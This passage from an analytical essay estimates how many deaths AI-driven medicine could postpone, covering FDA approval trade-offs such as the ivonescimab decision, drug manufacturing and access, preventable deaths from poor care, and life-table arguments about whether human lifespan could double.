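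Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs this way, and the 43 that work each arrive 3.4 years early, the median gain it has estimated for cancer drugs. Together, those 43 add about 146 years of useful treatment. If the other 57 don't work and each stay on the market for five years, they add 285 years of useless treatment. Early approval then does more good than harm only if a working drug helps about twice as many patients a year as one that doesn't work harms. If AI raised the share of working drugs to 80%, the required ratio would fall from 2 to about 0.4.

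This calculation understates the value of accelerated approval, because some of the 57 may work even though no one has proved it. The balance also depends on who takes the drug, since dying patients can reasonably accept more doubt than healthy people taking a preventive pill.

### The ivonescimab decision

On 15 November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the companies Akeso and Summit. It blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. The trial, called HARMONi, randomly assigned 438 patients to chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. Leighl (2026), in *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab*, gives the results:

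| | Ivonescimab | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 6.8 months | 4.4 months | 0.52 (0.41–0.66) |
| Median survival | 16.8 months | 14.0 months | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
| Survival after longer follow-up | | | 0.76 (0.61–0.95) |
| Patients with severe side effects from treatment | 51.4% | 43.6% | |

The drug clearly delayed tumour growth, but the confidence interval for survival in the planned analysis included 1, the value for no effect. The FDA decided that slower tumour growth without a statistically significant gain in survival didn't justify the drug's risks. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Summit Seeks Cancer Drug’s Approval Despite US Regulator Warning* (2025) had reported that the agency considered the data too weak.

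The later analysis passes the usual statistical test, but the FDA wouldn't accept an analysis that the company hadn't planned in advance, according to MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026). If companies could keep checking until a result looked good, more drugs that don't work would pass. Leighl thinks the FDA may also have considered the history of VEGF drugs, which have often delayed tumour growth without extending life. One of them, bevacizumab, lost its approval for breast cancer for that reason.

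HARMONi was probably too small to show whether the drug extends survival. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.79 reliably takes about 565 deaths, more than the number of patients in the trial. The width of the confidence interval implies that about 260 patients had died by the planned analysis. With so few deaths, a drug with exactly this benefit would miss statistical significance about half the time. Leighl, who worked on the trial and acknowledges her bias, believes the survival gain is real.

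If she is right, delaying approval shortens patients' lives. Summit says that over 14,000 Americans a year would be eligible for the treatment, according to OncoDaily's *Summit Therapeutics Announces FDA Acceptance of BLA Seeking Approval of Ivonescimab*. If each of them gained 2.8 months, a year's delay would mean about 3,300 years of life lost. If the drug doesn't extend life, approving it would give about 1,100 more patients a year severe side effects, in exchange for slower tumour growth. On these numbers alone, approval looks attractive even if the benefit is uncertain, and China has already approved the drug. But other companies would learn from an approval that they can run trials too small to measure survival.

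Summit now has results from another trial, which compared ivonescimab with the PD-1 drug Keytruda, both given with chemotherapy. Ivonescimab reduced the risk of tumour growth or death by 30%, but survival so far shows only a "favorable trend" (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*), so the FDA may soon face the same choice.

The drugs Amodei has in mind would rarely cause this problem. If a drug cut deaths by 70%, 22 deaths would be enough to show it, and the existing rules would allow approval. Looser rules would matter more for drugs with modest effects, which are also the most likely to turn out useless.

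### Months of regulatory time to enter

These values are judgments about how much time reform could save on an average new drug, compared with today.

| Months saved | No reform | Partial reform | Sweeping reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the first human trial | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Producing the evidence regulators require | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Review of the finished data | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 15 | 43 |

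Partial reform would bring American preparation times down to China's 220 days, extend surrogate endpoints to a few more diseases and cut review from a year to 8 months. Under sweeping reform, regulators would give every drug the two-month review promised under vouchers, and would accept surrogate endpoints and overlapping trial phases for most diseases.

The earlier values for faster discovery and trials already include the savings in the first two rows, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Only the review savings are new. They shorten the whole path from 8 years to 7.7 in the middle case and from 4.5 to 3.7 in the high case, and leave the low case at 12. If AI is very capable but there is no reform, adding the first two rows back to the high case gives about 7.3 years. The path would take longer if the FDA didn't hire enough reviewers to avoid a queue.

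AI could draft a better drug law in minutes and estimate its effects, but legislators have to pass it and officials have to apply it. Political turnover can also undo reforms. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee for FDA commissioner in November 2026. The acting commissioner, Diamantas, then resigned, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will replace him. An estimate should therefore set the date of reform separately from the date of powerful AI, and should do so for more than one country, because only about 5% of the world's deaths occur in the United States.

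## Making treatments and getting them to patients

After regulators approve a drug, it still has to be manufactured, paid for and delivered. These steps determine coverage and much of the build-up in the lives-saved formula. How long they take depends partly on the kind of treatment AI discovers.

### From pills to cells made for one patient

Most pills contain small molecules that chemists assemble in general-purpose reactors, so a factory can switch from one drug to another. Antibodies are large proteins that companies make by growing cells in steel tanks, some of which hold 20,000 litres. To make an mRNA vaccine, manufacturers use enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA in a much smaller vessel, then wrap the mRNA in droplets of fat. They can make a different vaccine by changing only the template.

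Many gene therapies use viruses to carry a working gene into the patient's cells. Manufacturers get only small amounts of virus from each batch, and treating an adult's whole body can take thousands of times as much virus as treating an eye. CAR-T therapy is the hardest to scale up, because each batch starts with one patient's own immune cells and treats only that patient.

The figures below are rough, and the prices per patient or dose cover profit and research as well as manufacturing.

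| Treatment | Time to add large-scale capacity | Cost | What a tenfold rise in demand requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | Months to 2 years | Generic HIV pills: under $50 per patient a year | More batches, often in existing factories |
| Antibody | 3–5 years for a new factory | Over $1 billion for a large factory | New factories, unless some tanks are idle |
| mRNA | About a year, with emergency funding | COVID vaccine: about $20 a dose | More of the same equipment, and cold storage |
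| Gene therapy | 3–5 years | $2–4 million per patient in the US | Better virus yields or new factories |
| CAR-T | Several years, including staff training | $400,000–500,000 per patient in the US, before hospital care | Ten times as many separate batches |

AI could plan a factory and find ways to get more product from each tank, but builders would still have to construct the factory, and the company would have to make test batches and pass an inspection. AI could save more time by discovering treatments that are easier to make. For example, the first drugs that block the cholesterol protein PCSK9 were injected antibodies, whereas enlicitide is a pill that blocks the same protein. Researchers are also testing ways to reprogram immune cells inside the body, which would let a factory make CAR-T in bulk instead of making a separate batch for each patient.

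### The GLP-1 shortages

The weight-loss and diabetes drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide show how long it can take to expand production even when companies have plenty of money. Both are injections that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. According to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners (2025), the US shortage of semaglutide began in March 2022 for the weight-loss brand Wegovy and in August for the diabetes brand Ozempic. The FDA (2025) declared the semaglutide shortage over on 21 February 2025, 35 months after the Wegovy shortage began. BioPharma Dive reported that tirzepatide spent almost two years on the agency's shortage list.

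The manufacturers spent heavily throughout. Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide, put billions of dollars into new capacity and had seven sites starting up or under construction, according to Fierce Pharma's *Eli Lilly's Mounjaro, Zepbound back in stock after extended shortage, FDA says*. In February 2024 the parent company of Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, agreed to buy the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and pass three of its factories to Novo Nordisk. Buying a factory is faster than building one, but it adds nothing to the industry's total capacity. If AI led to dozens of successful injectable drugs at once, their makers would compete for the same factories.

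The end of the shortage also meant only that supply could meet US demand. More than a billion people worldwide have obesity, and most of them live in countries where few patients can pay American prices. Chemistry World's *Decision ends pharmacies’ permission to prepare versions of GLP-1 hormone mimics* adds that shortages of brand-name drugs are rare, because high profits give companies a reason to expand. Most shortages affect cheap generic drugs. A new treatment that has to be cheap to reach poor countries may therefore take longer to scale up than semaglutide did.

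### Access to CAR-T

CAR-T has cured some patients with blood cancers that had resisted every other treatment. About 50,000 people have received it since the FDA first approved it in 2017 (Lutton, 2025, *CAR T-cell treatment numbers may double by 2030 if committee is successful*). That is an average of about 6,000 a year, while cancer kills about 11 million people a year. Treating a million people a year would require about 170 times the average capacity so far, which would take 15 years to reach if capacity doubled every two years.

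Most patients eligible for CAR T-cell therapy don't get it, even in rich countries. pharmaphorum's *Breaking barriers to CAR T-cell therapy* puts access at about 2 in 10 eligible patients in the United States and 3 in 10 in Europe. SurvivorNet's *A Crisis of Access to CAR T-Cell Therapy* describes a study of individual records from American patients with a common lymphoma. In that study, 25% of those eligible for CAR-T as a second treatment received it, as did 35% of those eligible for it as a third.

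Manufacturing is only part of the reason that eligible patients don't receive CAR-T. In 2022, when about 70 American cancer centres could prescribe it, a centre might have dozens of eligible patients and far fewer manufacturing slots (Advisory Board, 2022). HMP Global Learning Network's *CAR T therapy access remains uneven despite specialist referral* reports that nearly half of the patients referred for CAR-T never received it. Among those who didn't, the disease progressed too quickly in 21%, another 21% had no suitable product, and 19% had concerns about side effects. Instant manufacturing could therefore have helped at most about a tenth of the referred patients. In seven rich countries that the IQVIA Institute compared, hospitals were also short of intensive-care beds, staff and appointments for collecting cells.

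Someone also has to agree to pay for treatments. Leyfman reports in *Global Access to CAR T-Cell Therapy Remains Highly Uneven* that health systems in the G20 countries pay for only 44% of the CAR-T uses that the FDA has approved. The agencies that advise on payment took a median of about 1.5 years after FDA approval to decide, and they often objected to small trials, a lack of comparison groups and short follow-up. If regulatory reforms let companies run smaller trials, some of the time saved before approval could be lost afterwards while payers wait for better evidence.

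### The small-economy argument

Barnett and colleagues argue that future medicine will depend on whole industries that don't exist yet, as well as on more factories, so better medical research alone can't deliver it.

The paper's main example is the MRI scanner. No amount of spending on medical research in 1925 could have put one in every large hospital. The magnet's superconducting coils need liquid helium to stay near absolute zero, and nobody could produce and distribute enough helium until the mid-20th century. The scanner also detects very faint radio signals, and the electronics for that were primitive before the 1940s. Turning the signals into a picture takes a fast computer, which hospitals couldn't afford until the 1970s. Most of these technologies came from people who weren't trying to build a medical scanner.

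Penicillin is another example. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it was little used outside the laboratory until the Second World War, when engineers learned to grow the mould in huge quantities. They drew on wartime experience of producing explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Similarly, the food industry developed refrigeration long before health workers used it to keep vaccines cold.

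Barnett and colleagues expect the same of treatments that could take human lifespans past 120, such as machines that repair cells molecule by molecule, or the regrowth of whole tissues. These would need new materials, extremely precise factories, and many workers to build and run those factories. Because people can manufacture AI that does workers' jobs, AI could remove the labour shortage that limits the size of the economy. On this view, AI that automates ordinary work across the economy will do more for health than AI that designs drugs.

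The argument is convincing for treatments of that kind, but it implies that they would arrive later. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how much larger the economy has to become. A tenfold increase, for example, would take 78 years at 3% annual growth, 24 years at 10% and 9 years at 30%. Even at 30%, a treatment that depended on this larger economy would be unavailable for most of the decade in which Amodei expects a century of progress.

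Penicillin is also a weaker example than the MRI scanner. Until 1940 nobody had purified enough of it to test it properly in animals, and doctors first treated patients with the purified drug in 1941. By 1944 American factories were supplying Allied armies. Most of the 16 years passed before anyone knew that penicillin was worth mass-producing, and the scale-up took about three. Existing industries made that speed possible, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the economy didn't have to grow tenfold first.

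The diseases that kill most people may not need new industries to make their treatments. Heart disease, the largest killer, has become much less deadly in rich countries thanks to cheap pills, ordinary hospital care and less smoking. Vaccines and antibiotics prevent many deaths from infection. Many cancer drugs are pills or antibodies, but some of the most effective treatments are as hard to make as CAR-T. Nobody can know how hard Alzheimer's treatments will be to make until the biology is clearer. Amodei sees a good chance that relatively simple treatments will prevent the disease once researchers understand it, while Barnett and colleagues think today's tools are inadequate.

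Their company, Mechanize, sells simulated tasks on which AI models practise work such as software engineering, so it has a commercial interest in the view that general automation matters more than medical AI. But the difficulty of delivering medicine strongly supports that view. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. A country that poor can't pay for many nurses, clinics or refrigerated trucks, whatever drugs researchers discover.

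### How quickly proven treatments reached people

In his 2024 essay, Amodei calls drug development overly cumbersome but says that drugs, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used". He contrasts them with nuclear power, a working technology that politics has held back. He also guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

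We can test both claims on several proven treatments. The HIV figures come from UNAIDS (2026), the UN's HIV programme, and the hepatitis C figure from UN News (2026). The worldwide vaccine figure comes from Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*. The blood pressure information comes from WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025) and a summary in The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine.

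| Treatment | In use since | Worldwide coverage | Rich and poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C cure | About 2015 | 20% of people with the infection treated after 9 years | About a third of known US patients cured in the first decade; Egypt did far better |
| HIV drug combinations | 1996 | 78% of people with HIV on treatment after 29 years | US deaths nearly halved within a year; only 7.6 million people worldwide had treatment in 2010 |
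| Pneumococcal vaccine for infants | 2000 | 71% after 25 years | About 90% of US infants within 7 years |
| Blood-pressure pills | Late 1950s | Just over 20% of people with high blood pressure have it under control | All recommended drugs generally available in 93% of rich countries and 28% of low-income ones |

Amodei is right that countries eventually deploy many medicines on a huge scale. The Center for Global Development reports that the time between identifying a microbe and vaccinating people widely against it has shortened. But none of the treatments in the table reached half the people who needed it worldwide within ten years, and they usually took longer in the poorest countries. HIV drugs took about 20 years, even with cheap generics and billions of dollars in aid.

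The table also suggests that price and manufacturing aren't the main obstacles to controlling blood pressure. The pills are cheap, and factories can make enough to meet demand. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so many people don't know they have it. Those who do know have to take pills every day for decades to prevent a stroke they may never have had anyway. A drug that slows ageing could have the same problem.

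Hepatitis C should have been much easier. According to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*, a 12-week treatment cures 95% of patients. Yet 240,000 people died of the infection in 2024, only 12% fewer than in 2015. Many infected people feel well and have never been tested, and the first pills cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient in the United States. Egypt negotiated low prices and used locally made generics. It screened nearly 50 million adults in seven months in 2018 and 2019, and treated most of those with a confirmed infection. Egypt is far from rich, so its campaign supports Amodei's hope that well-planned campaigns can spread a treatment quickly.

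His best examples are similar campaigns that eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. But those campaigns rely mostly on vaccines or simple precautions, which don't require health workers to see the same patient every month for life. He also notes that some discoveries would make delivery easier, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine.

Coverage can also stop rising or fall. UNICEF (2026) reports that 85% of infants received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025, and that coverage has stayed in a narrow range since 2009. About 13.5 million infants received no vaccines at all. Orlando Advocate's *‘Perilous moment’ threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response* reports that international aid fell by 23% in 2025, and that HIV testing fell by 22% in the worst-affected places.

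### COVID vaccines around the world

The COVID vaccines reached people faster than any of these treatments. Companies made more than 10 billion doses in 2021, and by the end of the year nearly 60% of the world's people had received at least one. But in low-income countries, fewer than 10% had. Rich countries had ordered most of the early doses, and India, a major producer, stopped exports for much of the year to vaccinate its own people.

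During the Covid vaccine rollout, a16z, an investment firm's publication, reported a common estimate that many low-income countries wouldn't be fully vaccinated before the end of 2022. Pessimists expected 2024. Even that was too hopeful, because in mid-2023 only about 30% of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. By then the world had more vaccine than it could use, but clinics in these countries lacked staff and cold storage, and many people didn't want a vaccine that had arrived after the worst waves. Their populations were also young, so most people had less to gain from vaccination than older Europeans did.

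The rollout was much faster in rich countries than in the poorest ones. With emergency funding and strong public demand, a new type of medicine reached most people in rich countries within a year of approval. The poorest countries had still reached less than a third of their people after two and a half years, and their coverage barely rose afterwards. Amodei worries about people who opt out of new treatments but expects most to accept them eventually. During an epidemic, though, some may accept a vaccine too late for it to help.

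### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

The best estimate of how many people die for lack of good care comes from Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*. They studied 61 treatable conditions in 137 low- and middle-income countries, mostly counting deaths before age 75. For each condition, they compared the share of patients who die with the average share in 23 rich countries with strong health systems:

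preventable deaths = cases × (share who die in the country − share who die in the reference countries)

If a country has 100,000 cases of a disease and 20% of patients die, compared with 8% in the reference countries, better care could prevent 12,000 deaths. Kruk and colleagues first excluded cases that good public health measures would have prevented, so a heart attack that less smoking would have averted doesn't count as a failure of health care.

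The study found 8.6 million such deaths in 2016. In 3.6 million of them, the patient hadn't used health care for the condition, and in the other 5.0 million, the patient had received poor care. Heart disease and strokes accounted for 2.8 million of the total. Public health measures could have prevented another 7.0 million deaths.

The estimate falls to 5.6 million if countries are compared with four well-performing middle-income countries, including Chile and Costa Rica, and rises to 13.3 million if cases that public health measures could prevent aren't subtracted. Records are poor in many countries, and some of the data on who uses health care dates from 2002–2003. *Healthcare Access vs. Quality Healthcare* gives a newer total of 9.5 million for 2024, but it is weaker evidence because it relies on projections compiled from other sources. A reasonable middle value is still 8.6 million, or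 about 14% of the 62 million annual deaths.

Rich countries also have gaps, though smaller ones. *Causes and extent of avoidable mortality across the european union* reports 90 deaths from treatable causes per 100,000 people in the EU in 2022, ranging from 59 in Sweden to 215 in Romania. If every EU country matched Sweden's rate, the EU's rate would fall by about a third, preventing on the order of 100,000 deaths a year.

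These figures weaken the claim that new discoveries are what medicine lacks. If the 2016 numbers still roughly hold, better care and public health measures that already exist could postpone about a quarter of all deaths, without a 14-year wait for a new drug. *Global Health 2050* (2024), a Lancet commission report, concludes that countries could by 2050 halve the chance of dying before age 70 if they focused their health spending. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* notes that Bangladesh, Viet Nam and Iran have each already halved it in 31 years or less.

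Even so, most deaths fall outside these estimates. Many are from cancers, dementia and the combined illnesses of old age, which even the best hospitals can't yet cure, and the claim is right about them. Lockwood, a critic of Amodei's essay, objects that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor because existing medicine hasn't reached much of the world. A new heart drug would indeed go to the same clinics that now fail to control blood pressure with cheap pills.

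Just bringing more people into those clinics may not help. Kruk and colleagues describe an Indian programme that paid women to give birth in health facilities. It reached more than 50 million women but didn't improve the survival of mothers or babies, partly because many of the facilities lacked staff who could handle complications. In an estimate of lives saved, coverage therefore has to mean the share of people who get a treatment in a form that works, which can be much lower than the share who get a prescription.

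### AI in clinics with few doctors

AI could help soonest with the 5.0 million deaths after poor care, because better decisions don't require a new drug. Amodei expects AI to improve disease modelling and the distribution of supplies, but he gives no trial results.

Some evidence suggests that AI can improve diagnosis. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, which OpenAI helped run, an AI system checked some clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt no better, so the study didn't show that fewer errors improved health.

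AI can also give patients their results before they go home. In RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda, an AI system examined photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage. Of the patients who needed to see a specialist, 51.5% went if they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited several days for a human to read the photographs. Almost half of those who got immediate results still didn't go.

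If AI prevented deaths from poor care in the same proportion as it prevented treatment errors in Nairobi, it would postpone about 650,000 deaths a year. This estimate is probably too high for today's systems, because many errors in primary care do no lasting harm, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the clinic has run out of the drug. More capable AI could prevent more errors, but patients would still need nurses to insert drips and surgeons to operate.

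An estimate should count any deaths that AI postpones by improving existing care separately, with a much shorter delay than for new drugs. Including them in the treatable share for new drugs would hide the difference in delay.

### Coverage and build-up to enter

The values below are judgments. Build-up is the time from a treatment's approval to its full coverage, so a drug approved five years later also reaches full coverage five years later. "Low" means the fewest deaths postponed, so it has the longest build-up.

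| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, average treatment | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Build-up, average treatment | 25 years | 15 | 7 |
| Coverage, cells made for each patient | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Build-up, cells made for each patient | 30 years | 20 | 10 |

The low coverage value matches the figures for hepatitis C cures and blood-pressure control. The middle value is about the global average if rich countries, which have roughly a fifth of all deaths, reached 80% and the rest reached 40%. The high value is close to the figures for HIV drugs and childhood vaccines. Going much higher would require reaching people whom vaccination programmes have missed for decades.

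A build-up of 25 years is typical of HIV drugs and the pneumococcal vaccine. A build-up of seven years is within Amodei's range of 5 to 10, and it requires simple treatments, early investment in factories, and campaigns as effective as Egypt's in many countries at once. Powerful AI could help plan those campaigns, but governments and donors would have to fund them.

These two inputs change the result a great deal. The worked example at the start gave a total of about 140 million deaths postponed over the first twenty years. With the same drugs and delay, the total is 19 million using the low values for an average treatment, 81 million using the middle values and 223 million using the high values.

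## From new treatments to deaths postponed

To estimate lives saved, we still have to know what share of deaths new treatments could postpone and how many years each patient would gain. Both depend on what else would have killed the patient. If a new drug cures a 75-year-old man of cancer, he still has the heart and arteries of a 75-year-old, and he may die of a stroke at 83. Demographers call these other threats competing causes of death. Because of them, curing a disease lengthens the average life by less than the disease's death toll suggests.

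### The life-table method

A life table shows how long 100,000 imaginary newborns would live if the death rates of a single year applied throughout their lives. *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* includes one for the United States in 2012. The risk of dying in the first year of life is 0.598%, so 598 babies die and 99,402 reach their first birthday. The survivors each live a full year and the others live part of one, for a total of 99,474 years. Repeating this for every age and adding up the years gives 7,882,683. Dividing that by the 100,000 newborns gives a life expectancy of 78.8 years.

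To find out what a cure would add, demographers set the disease's death rate to zero at every age, leave all other death rates alone and recalculate the table. If *q* is the risk of dying at some age and *r* is the disease's share of those deaths, the new risk is

*q*′ = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1 − *r*)

In the 2012 table, 45,578 people are still alive at 84, and 7.48% of them (3,409) die within a year. If cancer causes a fifth of those deaths (682), eliminating it lowers the risk to 6.03%, and about 2,750 people die. That is about 660 fewer deaths rather than 682, because about 20 of the people spared from cancer die of something else within the same year. The rest don't gain much time, since the average American of 84 has 7 years left.

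*The adult mortality profile by cause of death* describes such results as a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast. A smoker who avoids lung cancer still has a higher risk of heart disease, so assuming that he faces only average risks overstates the gain.

### Published gains from curing diseases

The US government's *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer more than 3. Olshansky describes similar results from his own work in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*. He studies ageing populations at the University of Illinois Chicago and has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is approaching a limit. A book extract published by InformIT considers the cumulative effect of successive cures for an American woman who was 50 in 1990 and could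 expect to live 31 more years. Hayflick (2002), a biologist of ageing, gives a figure for the effect of eliminating three major causes together.

| Eliminated | Years gained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | About 3 | Olshansky; US life tables; InformIT |
| Heart disease | About 4 to 4.5 | US life tables; Olshansky |
| Cancer and heart disease | 8 | InformIT |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke | About 15 | Hayflick |
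| Cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes | 16 | InformIT |
| All fatal diseases | Life expectancy reaches about 90 | Olshansky |

In the InformIT figures, curing cancer adds 3 years to life expectancy, curing heart disease as well adds another 5, and curing stroke and diabetes adds another 8. Each cure adds more years when fewer other diseases remain to cause death. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports that in Japan, the gain from eliminating cancer rose from 2.0 years for men in 1965 to 3.8 in 1995. The same effect probably helps explain this rise, since stroke killed more people than cancer in 1965.

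A simple rule reproduces most of the table. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives a 68-year-old the risk of a 60-year-old, and adds about eight years of life. In general,

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − share of deaths removed at every age))

| Share of deaths removed | Years gained |
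|---|---|
| 18%, the world's share from cancer | 2.3 |
| 32%, the share from heart disease | 4.5 |
| 50%, both together | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99.85% | 75 |

The rule also fits the 1990 paper that began Olshansky's argument. Its abstract, reproduced on the blog archerships, estimates that cures for the major degenerative diseases would reduce overall mortality by 75%. American life expectancy was then about 75, so the rule gives 91, close to Olshansky's 90. The last row shows that if people kept ageing at the usual rate, medicine would have to prevent all but about one in 660 of the deaths that now occur at each age to double life expectancy from 75 to 150.

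### What slower ageing would add

Slowing ageing would lengthen the eight years it takes for a person's risk of dying to double. If a treatment lengthened it to 16 years, a woman who started at 50, with 31 years left to live, would gain about 17 years, compared with 3 from a cure for cancer. Under the same assumptions, she would gain about 34 years by starting at 30 but only 6 by starting at 70. So a drug that only slows ageing would do least for the people closest to death. They make up most of the 62 million in a lives-saved estimate, and they would need a treatment that reverses ageing.

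The gains are far larger if ageing stops. If the woman's risk of dying stayed at its level at 50, about 0.4% a year, she would live another 250 years on average, about 219 more than the 31 she could otherwise expect. (The 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's argument comes from holding the risk at a young adult's level.) Even a 5% chance of stopping ageing at 50 would therefore add about 11 years to her life expectancy, while halving her risk of dying at every age would add only 8, even if it were certain to happen. An estimate can easily depend more on the estimator's opinion about ageing than on all the other inputs combined.

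### Amodei's case for a doubled lifespan

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to 150, among the things a compressed century might achieve. His main argument is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. He admits that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases, but thinks science would probably find a way, because smooth trends in complicated things always combine many different causes. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live 200 years, so humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit.

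The trend in life expectancy is the weakest of these arguments. Most of the American gains came from fewer infectious deaths among infants and children, according to PRB, a population research organisation. Saving a baby can add seventy years to a life, but a country can eliminate most infant deaths only once. World life expectancy at birth has risen by 28 years since 1950. The remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old has risen by about the same proportion, but that is only 7 years, from 11 to 18. Another rise of that proportion would give a 65-year-old 29 remaining years and take them to 94, well short of 150.

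The animal evidence is better, because it concerns ageing itself. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that treatments against ageing extend maximum lifespan in animals by postponing many diseases at once, whereas human medicine has so far treated diseases one at a time. But the effects seem to shrink in more complex animals. Rapamycin, a drug used to suppress the immune system in transplant patients, extended the lives of mice by 14–26%, according to the website Live in the Future. Even a 50% increase would raise a life expectancy of 75 only to about 112. The turtles are vertebrates that can live 200 years, but this doesn't prove that a drug can make an existing human body age as theirs do.

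### Whether life expectancy is nearing a limit

In 2024, Olshansky and three colleagues tested the trend using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-living populations had risen by an average of only 6.5 years since 1990, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

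Critics replied that national averages are the wrong test. *Human life expectancies are still rising* tracks the highest national life expectancy in the world each year and finds that it is still rising in a straight line, as it has since 1840. Both findings can be true, since gains can slow in one country while another overtakes it. The record is better evidence about whether a biological limit is near, but national averages better indicate how many years ordinary people will gain. Two demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research also argued that forecasters shouldn't ignore more optimistic scenarios, though they agreed that further progress would be difficult.

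Regional data gives the critics some support. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. The table shows the average annual rise in life expectancy, in days.

| | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-lived tenth of regions | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
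| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Shortest-lived tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

The leading regions slowed much less than the others, which would be surprising if they had reached a biological limit. The slowdown elsewhere was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which better care or healthier habits could prevent.

Forecasts for people already born are less encouraging. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. The highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938, but is forecast to rise by only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year after that. More than half of the slowdown is because deaths before age five had already become so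 rare that reducing them further could add little to life expectancy.

This evidence doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast, but it shows how much the forecast depends on changing ageing itself. A century of progress at the 2010s pace of Western Europe's leading regions would add about 21 years to life expectancy for men and 12 for women. The other 54 to 63 years of his doubling would have to come from treatments unlike those behind the recent gains. Olshansky would partly agree, since he thinks large increases are out of reach only as long as ageing stays the same. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" because he believes medicine can modify ageing.

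### Human trials against ageing

No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people, and a direct test could take years or decades. Rapamycin has some of the best evidence from animals. In the PEARL trial, healthy adults took 5 or 10 mg a week or a placebo for 48 weeks, and there was no significant change in abdominal fat, the main outcome. The trial was too short to detect a longer life. In March 2026 the US National Institute on Aging announced funding for another rapamycin trial, in San Antonio, according to Live in the Future.

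Some researchers use ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that six clocks based on blood proteins gave younger ages in the trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug. But the patients had a serious lung disease, and easing it might make their blood proteins look younger even if the rest of the body aged as fast as before. A trial in people without the disease could separate the two effects.

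The most ambitious approach is reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. In April, a doctor in California injected ER-100, a gene therapy that delivers three genes to cells in the eye, into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). He was the first participant in a trial of the method (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The treatment restored vision in mice and nonhuman primates but remains unproven in people (Griffin, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, 2026). If it works, it will be strong evidence that doctors can repair one aged tissue, but rejuvenating the same person's heart, brain and blood vessels would be a much larger task.

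According to Cure's *The Longevity Biotech Readouts to Watch Through 2027* (2026), several start-ups are expected to begin their first human trials or report early data by the end of 2027. The results could show whether the treatments are safe and change the biology as intended, but they will come too early to show whether anyone lives longer.

### Constructing the no-AI baseline

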